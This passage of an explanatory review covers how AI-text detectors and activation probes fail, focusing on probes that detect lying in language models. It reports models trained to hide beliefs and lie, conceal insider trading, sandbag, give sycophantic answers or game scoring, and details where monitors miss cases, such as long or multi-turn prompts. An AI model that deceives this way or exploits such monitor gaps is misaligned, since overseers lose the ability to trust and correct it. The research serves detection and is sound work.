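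Different models also tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version. Models failed 78 of 108 tries at that version, compared with 11 tries at the other three combined. Random errors wouldn't concentrate like this, so something about that version probably misleads models from different companies, even though the researchers considered all four versions equivalent.

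In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the solution to a well-known puzzle even though the researchers had changed a key detail. These errors look very much like reliance on a shortcut, with the familiar wording serving as a proxy for the familiar problem. But 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, which need not involve a shortcut.

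The scores don't measure how often these models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Human volunteers also made mistakes, answering the original version of each question correctly 91% of the time. The researchers didn't test whether the volunteers would be consistent over 16 tries.

### How the failures appear

Many of these failures come with no warning. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes how a detector that locates objects such as cars and people may find nothing in a badly blurred or noisy image and assign high confidence to that result. The paper proposes a separate score for how far an image's quality is from that of clean training images, whatever the image shows. This score can warn a user that the camera is working in bad conditions,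 but it doesn't predict whether a particular answer is wrong, and a new camera may need a new threshold.

Language models can express doubt in words, but often don't. On the questions they failed in Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models hedged 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. The researchers didn't record how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether hedging is a useful sign of error.

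An average can also hide failures that mainly affect one group. When Nakajima and Mizuno had language models rewrite abstracts, Pangram classified 45% of the rewrites in the health sciences as human, compared with 27% in the social sciences. Honest authors in the health sciences would therefore compete with more undetected rewrites. Some groups may be too small for most tests to reveal a problem. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI text.

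Some detectors get worse gradually. In Becker and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell steadily as they degraded the images, so someone who checked regularly would have seen the trend. AI-text detectors can fail suddenly when a company releases a new language model.

Nakajima and Mizuno tested detectors on 23 language models' rewrites of 4,000 abstracts. The models were released between June 2023 and August 2026. For each of the 20 models with predecessors from the same company, they trained a new detector on the predecessors' rewrites and set its threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of these models, but only 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The detector for Meta's previous release had caught 99%.

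Differences in vocabulary were a better guide to whether a detector still worked than its age was. The more the word frequencies of two models' rewrites differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (rank correlation −0.85). Age was a poor guide. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and its successors, while one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by the much later Qwen3.8. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer had the largest changes in vocabulary from their predecessors. A journal could therefore check a new model's vocabulary on the day of its release, before any author had submitted text written with it.

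Pangram had different weak points from the detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained. It missed only 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites, but 80% of Muse-Glimmer's. (The company retired that version of Pangram in September 2026, after the test.)

Retraining helps but has drawbacks. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a single detector on rewrites by all 23 models, it flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. When they ran 23 separate detectors and flagged a text if any of them did, they caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged one human abstract in eight. Older models also need to stay in the training data, because people still use them and detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

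## Detectors that read a language model's internal activity

Detectors of AI-written text can use only the finished text, and some of them stopped working when a new model tended to use different words. A company that runs a language model can also monitor the activity inside it while it writes. Developers hope this activity can reveal that a model is lying when its answer does not. The need for internal monitoring may be growing, because monitors that read a model's written reasoning could start to miss more. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

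### Training a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that appears in many of these studies, each list has 8,192 numbers. These numbers are the model's activations. A linear probe takes the list x from one layer and computes

score = w·x + b,

where w holds one weight for each number and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until examples of the target get high scores and other examples get low ones. The language model itself doesn't change. To score a whole response, developers usually average over its tokens.

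The vector w defines a direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and the score measures how far along it the activations lie. The last layer of an image classifier does much the same calculation, so when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their bird classifier, they in effect trained a new probe.

Probes need little computation, because the model produces its activations anyway. They also need little data, often only tens or hundreds of labelled examples. But a probe with thousands of weights can separate a few hundred examples perfectly along many different directions, and the labels don't determine which of those directions will work under other conditions.

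### What to label as a lie

It is harder to label a statement as a lie than to label a photograph as showing a cow. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A researcher can look up whether a statement is false, but not whether a model believes it. If developers train a model to say that the sky is green, it is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the words by reflex.

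Researchers often try to establish what a model believes by asking it the same question twice. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked a model a question neutrally, then again under pressure, for example after telling it to protect a family's public image. They flagged conflicting answers as possible lies. When they had GPT-5 review these cases with full information about each one, about a quarter of the labels changed. Many models that had seemed to give in to a user's opinion had probably just varied their answers at random. Role-play was also hard to label, because a model acting as a press officer may represent what it is doing as playing a part, or its beliefs may change with the role.

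Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) point out that showing a model secretly believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies they can detect in at least one setting. So they trained 13 versions of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and checked for the hidden belief in that reasoning. One version believed that its user was a woman. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine form. When asked directly, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, then answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

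Other researchers had already trained models to lie, but Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A detector could therefore fail on such a model either because the detector was flawed or because the model was not lying.

### From blue whales to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) got round the problem of belief during training by labelling instructions instead. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how such a probe works:

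- Take a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
- Insert it as the model's own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
- Record the activations, leaving out the last five tokens, so that the probe can't simply read off whether the statement turned out to be true.
- Train the probe to tell which instruction the model had received.

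The model doesn't write these training responses, so researchers call them off-policy. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on richer scenarios, such as one in which a model concealed insider trading and one in which it deliberately did badly on a safety test (sandbagging). Although the probe was trained on one-line facts, its AUROC was above 0.96, and the researchers reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false alarm rate of 1%.

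When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73.2%. A wrong threshold doesn't affect AUROC, but it matters to anyone who uses the probe. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, the corrected probe misses 27 of them instead of 4. It raises about 1,000 false alarms either way, so even at the original catch rate, fewer than one in ten alarms would flag a deceptive response.

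### New kinds of lie

The same kind of probe did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues tried it on ten sets of responses from Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google. Its AUROC averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but 0.374 on a set of scenarios that pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned. A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and here it means the probe tended to score honest answers higher than lies.

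One of their examples suggests why. They told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues think the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe may also have responded more to the instruction than to the answer. It was trained to tell which instruction the model had received, and an instruction to protect Boeing's reputation has something in common with an instruction to deceive.

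The researchers also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5%. They take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the lie is about. But we would expect the same result from probes that detect the instruction itself.

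Probes of this type also did poorly on Liars' Bench (2025), a large collection of lies for testing detectors. Cooney and colleagues report that the probes performed close to chance in many of its settings.

Off-policy training might be the cause, since a model may process text written for it differently from a lie it generates itself. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) cites a finding by Kirch and colleagues that the way researchers generate training data matters most for behaviours defined by intent, such as deception.

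Hopkins and colleagues tested this explanation with lies that the models had produced themselves. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. They then fine-tuned the weights of models from Google's Gemma 3 family, instead of adding a probe, to make the models answer whether they had lied. Training on half of the types of lie raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but AUROC on the other half reached only 0.70 to 0.75. Off-policy data therefore can't be the whole explanation.

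Whether a detector worked in a new setting seemed to depend on surface similarity to the setting it was trained on. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability also worked on feigned weakness at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Larger models often did better without special training. Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when it was simply given a transcript and asked whether the AI in it had lied. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) likewise found that asking a censored model to classify its own response was a strong baseline, though probes took less compute and time than methods that make the model write at length.

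The hardest test so far is detecting lies that a model has been trained to tell without being prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors: an existing probe, a new probe of their own, an older classifier based on how likely the model was to say yes or no to follow-up questions, and a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, the medians for the two probes and the follow-up classifier were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the new probe fell to 0.65 and the two older methods fell to 0.52 and 0.50. Only the language model that read the reasoning did well, at 0.82, and it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

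A probe that relied partly on the prompt would show this kind of drop, because the instruction to lie accompanies every prompted lie but is absent when the lying comes from training.

### General and specific signs of truth

Poor transfer could mean that a model has no general representation of truth or lying, or that it has one the probe failed to find. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, designed experiments to separate these explanations. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others.

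The same probes almost completely failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To produce these lies, the researchers first asked Llama 3.3 70B a science or mathematics question. They then asked it again after introducing the user as, for example, a mathematician with a doctorate from Berkeley who favoured a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For comparison, they used cases with the same user and question in which the model kept its original answer.

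The probes also failed on a second set, but this failure partly depends on what the researchers counted as lying. They told the model to pretend to be dishonest. They then counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones, so a perfect detector of false statements would mislabel every case.

A single probe trained on all the types together did about as well on each type as a probe trained on that type alone. So a direction existed that worked for every type, including sycophancy, but the probes trained on narrower data had not found it. The researchers found several such directions by repeatedly training a probe, removing its direction from the activations and training another. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate on every type. After removing the shared directions, they could still find others that worked on one type and were close to chance on the rest.

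This would explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models have one "truth direction" or many. It is also a concrete example of the disjunction problem. A probe trained on facts about geography can learn a mixture of general and specific directions, and nothing in the geography data distinguishes them. The general direction appeared only when the training data included sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

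### Why some probes carry over

Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions and could explain almost exactly which probes would transfer. The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It weights all 8,192 dimensions equally, although the activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes may differ a great deal in dimensions where the activations hardly vary, but this has almost no effect on their scores.

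The Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this with Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the new setting, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

Two probes can mostly agree even when their ordinary cosine is strongly negative. In an invented example with two dimensions, the probes u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the activations have a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, and the two are uncorrelated, then uᵀΣv is 1 − 0.09 and each term under the root is 1 + 0.09. The cosine weighted by covariance is therefore 0.91/1.09, or about 0.83.

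The measure has the same formula as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new examples, so it is less surprising that it predicts transfer. If v comes from a probe that was trained in the new setting and works almost perfectly there, then a probe whose scores closely follow v's must also rank the new examples well. Across pairs of data sets, the measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

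However, a developer can't use it to predict whether a probe will still work after a change. Estimating Σ takes only unlabelled activations from the new setting, but training the second probe requires labels from that setting. A developer who has those labels can measure the old probe's AUROC directly or use the new probe instead. The theorems about changed environments have the same limitation, because unlabelled inputs can't show whether any single rule works in both environments.

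### Choosing what the probe can use

If the useful information is already in the activations, developers might get a better probe by restricting which parts of them it can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They reduced the activations to their top 100 principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them.

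They then searched for the components that helped most in each new setting. They chose these using labels from that setting, but always fitted the probe's weights to the role-play data. They needed only 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the setting.

| What the role-play probe could use | Reports that hide insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
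| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The figures are AUROCs. In the bottom row, the probe comes close to one trained on the new setting itself, so role-play examples can train a probe almost as well as examples from the new setting, provided that another method selects the components it uses. The probe's own weights did not identify those components. When Yoo and Skapars kept the components it weighted most heavily, it transferred no better than before.

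The method in the middle row used no data from the new settings. A language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast and rated how well it would generalise. This closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. The approach is a promising way to bring in outside knowledge, much as a person can guess that grass isn't part of a cow. So far the evidence comes from one small model and one training set. A third test was uninformative because the ordinary probe already did well on it.

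### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue that researchers should stop looking for a universal detector because lies vary so much. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and forgery, and trained a probe on each. When they picked the best probe for each of their ten test sets, mean AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is an upper limit because they used the test labels to choose the probes. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, averaged 0.721.

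In a fairer test, they generated new examples of each kind of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should work. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 kinds, but it was among the three best for only 8. They advise companies to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train probes for those. Ying and colleagues would instead mix all the kinds together in training. Both approaches require the developer to anticipate the kinds of deception a model might use.

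How varied a probe's training data needs to be depends on the target. Checkervarty trained probes for three targets on conversations of several kinds, then tested how well training on one kind carried over to the others. On real conversations of the other kinds, AUROC was 0.87 for recognising high-stakes situations, 0.75 for replies that could harm a person, and 0.59 for whether a reply had followed the user's instructions. A model can fail to follow instructions in unrelated ways, such as refusing for no good reason or contradicting a document the user supplied, and training on examples of one failure did little to help the probe detect another.

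Each kind was easy to learn by itself, and around ten examples were typically enough for half of the possible improvement. Checkervarty didn't test deception, but results from Hopkins and colleagues suggest that deception is closer to instruction-following than to high-stakes situations.

### Probes at work in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of probes in a widely used product. The probes were meant to detect prompts asking Google's model for help with cyberattacks. This target is easier to label because security experts could read a short prompt and decide whether it was an attack, without knowing what Gemini believed.

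The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. But users can give Gemini prompts of up to about a million tokens, including entire codebases. When long prompts like these contained an attack request, an ordinary linear probe missed it 99% of the time.

Averaging explains much of this failure. Suppose that each token in an attack request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average score is above 0. A 100-token prompt containing a 20-token attack request averages 1.2, so the probe flags it. If the same request appears in a 100,000-token prompt, the average falls to almost −1 and the probe misses it.

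| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weighting of tokens) | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| The same, using the highest-scoring tokens | 8% | 0% | 44% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
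| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |

Using only the highest-scoring tokens stops the rest of the prompt from diluting the signal. But a long prompt contains more tokens that might score highly by chance, and this version flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It nearly matched the probe trained on long prompts, even though its own training data included none.

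The new design succeeded because it builds in the fact that an attack request takes up a small stretch of text, however long the prompt is. Marr and Poggio had similarly built facts about surfaces into their network. The researchers could predict how to repair the old probe because they understood which regularity it had relied on.

The selected probe still missed 26% of conversations that start innocently and, over several turns, become requests for an attack, even though its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and varied training data. They also combined the two kinds of detector, sending the language model only the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was unsure. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the estimates are uncertain. Google used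 these findings when it introduced probes in Gemini.

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and their limits are poorly understood.

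### Does anything tie the activity to deception?

Ullman could prove that points moving independently would almost never look rigid. Nobody has a comparable proof that lying must leave a particular trace in a network, but a model that reliably avoids the truth must be using information about the truth, unless it has memorised the wrong answers. Similarly, someone who gets every question wrong on a 20-question test with four options per question almost certainly knows the answers, because a guesser would get them all wrong only about 0.3% of the time. This argument doesn't establish where in the network the information is, or whether it looks the same for every lie.

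Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looked for a trace of the conflict between what a model knows and what it says. Nyoma trained one small model to answer questions correctly, except after a trigger word, when it gave wrong answers. A second model learned only the wrong answers. The measure was residual rank, the share of the activity that remains after removing its eight strongest patterns:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σ),

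where each σ is the strength of one pattern, in order from the largest. When the two models gave the same wrong answers, residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high in the one that had also learned the right ones.

The comparison shows that the measure isn't just responding to wrong answers. But only the first model's prompts contained a trigger word, so that model might have learned to give a wrong answer automatically whenever the trigger appeared, with no conflict involved. In later tests without special training, larger models had a higher residual rank when told to lie than when answering the same questions honestly. Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length in one model, and the difference remained. In the smallest of these models, however, honest mistakes also had a raised residual rank, so the measure may partly reflect uncertainty. Nyoma also trained probes that transferred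 perfectly from geography to science and history, but concedes that they may have learned the wording shared by all the prompts for lies.

Even a reliable sign that a model represents the truth while writing something false wouldn't be specific to deception, because the same conflict can also occur when the model writes a story or invents wrong options for a quiz. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. The sign's value depends on how common such harmless cases are compared with deception. If 5% of a model's responses are fiction and 0.1% are deceptive, a probe that flags every deceptive response and half of the fiction will be right in fewer than 4% of its alarms.

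Some falsehoods may involve no conflict for a probe to find. Hopkins and colleagues used examples to teach models that the right option in a quiz had a star beside it. The models then chose wrong answers with stars, and when asked why, they gave reasons based on the subject of the question without mentioning the star. Although they had labelled these explanations as lies, the researchers suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the star's effect on the choice. In that case, the model is making up a plausible reason without hiding anything. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored. Such a signal can be useful to a monitor, but by itself it doesn't establish that the model knows what it is doing.

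The link between activations and lying can also change when developers train the model further. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after they were trained as chat assistants. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the general direction at all. When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller model's activations along most of the specific directions, it favoured correct answers slightly more, but pushing along the general direction made it favour them slightly less. They suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, which a probe can read but which has no effect of its own on the output. If so, further training could change the specific directions that make up the sum, and a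 developer would have to retest the probe to find out whether it still worked.
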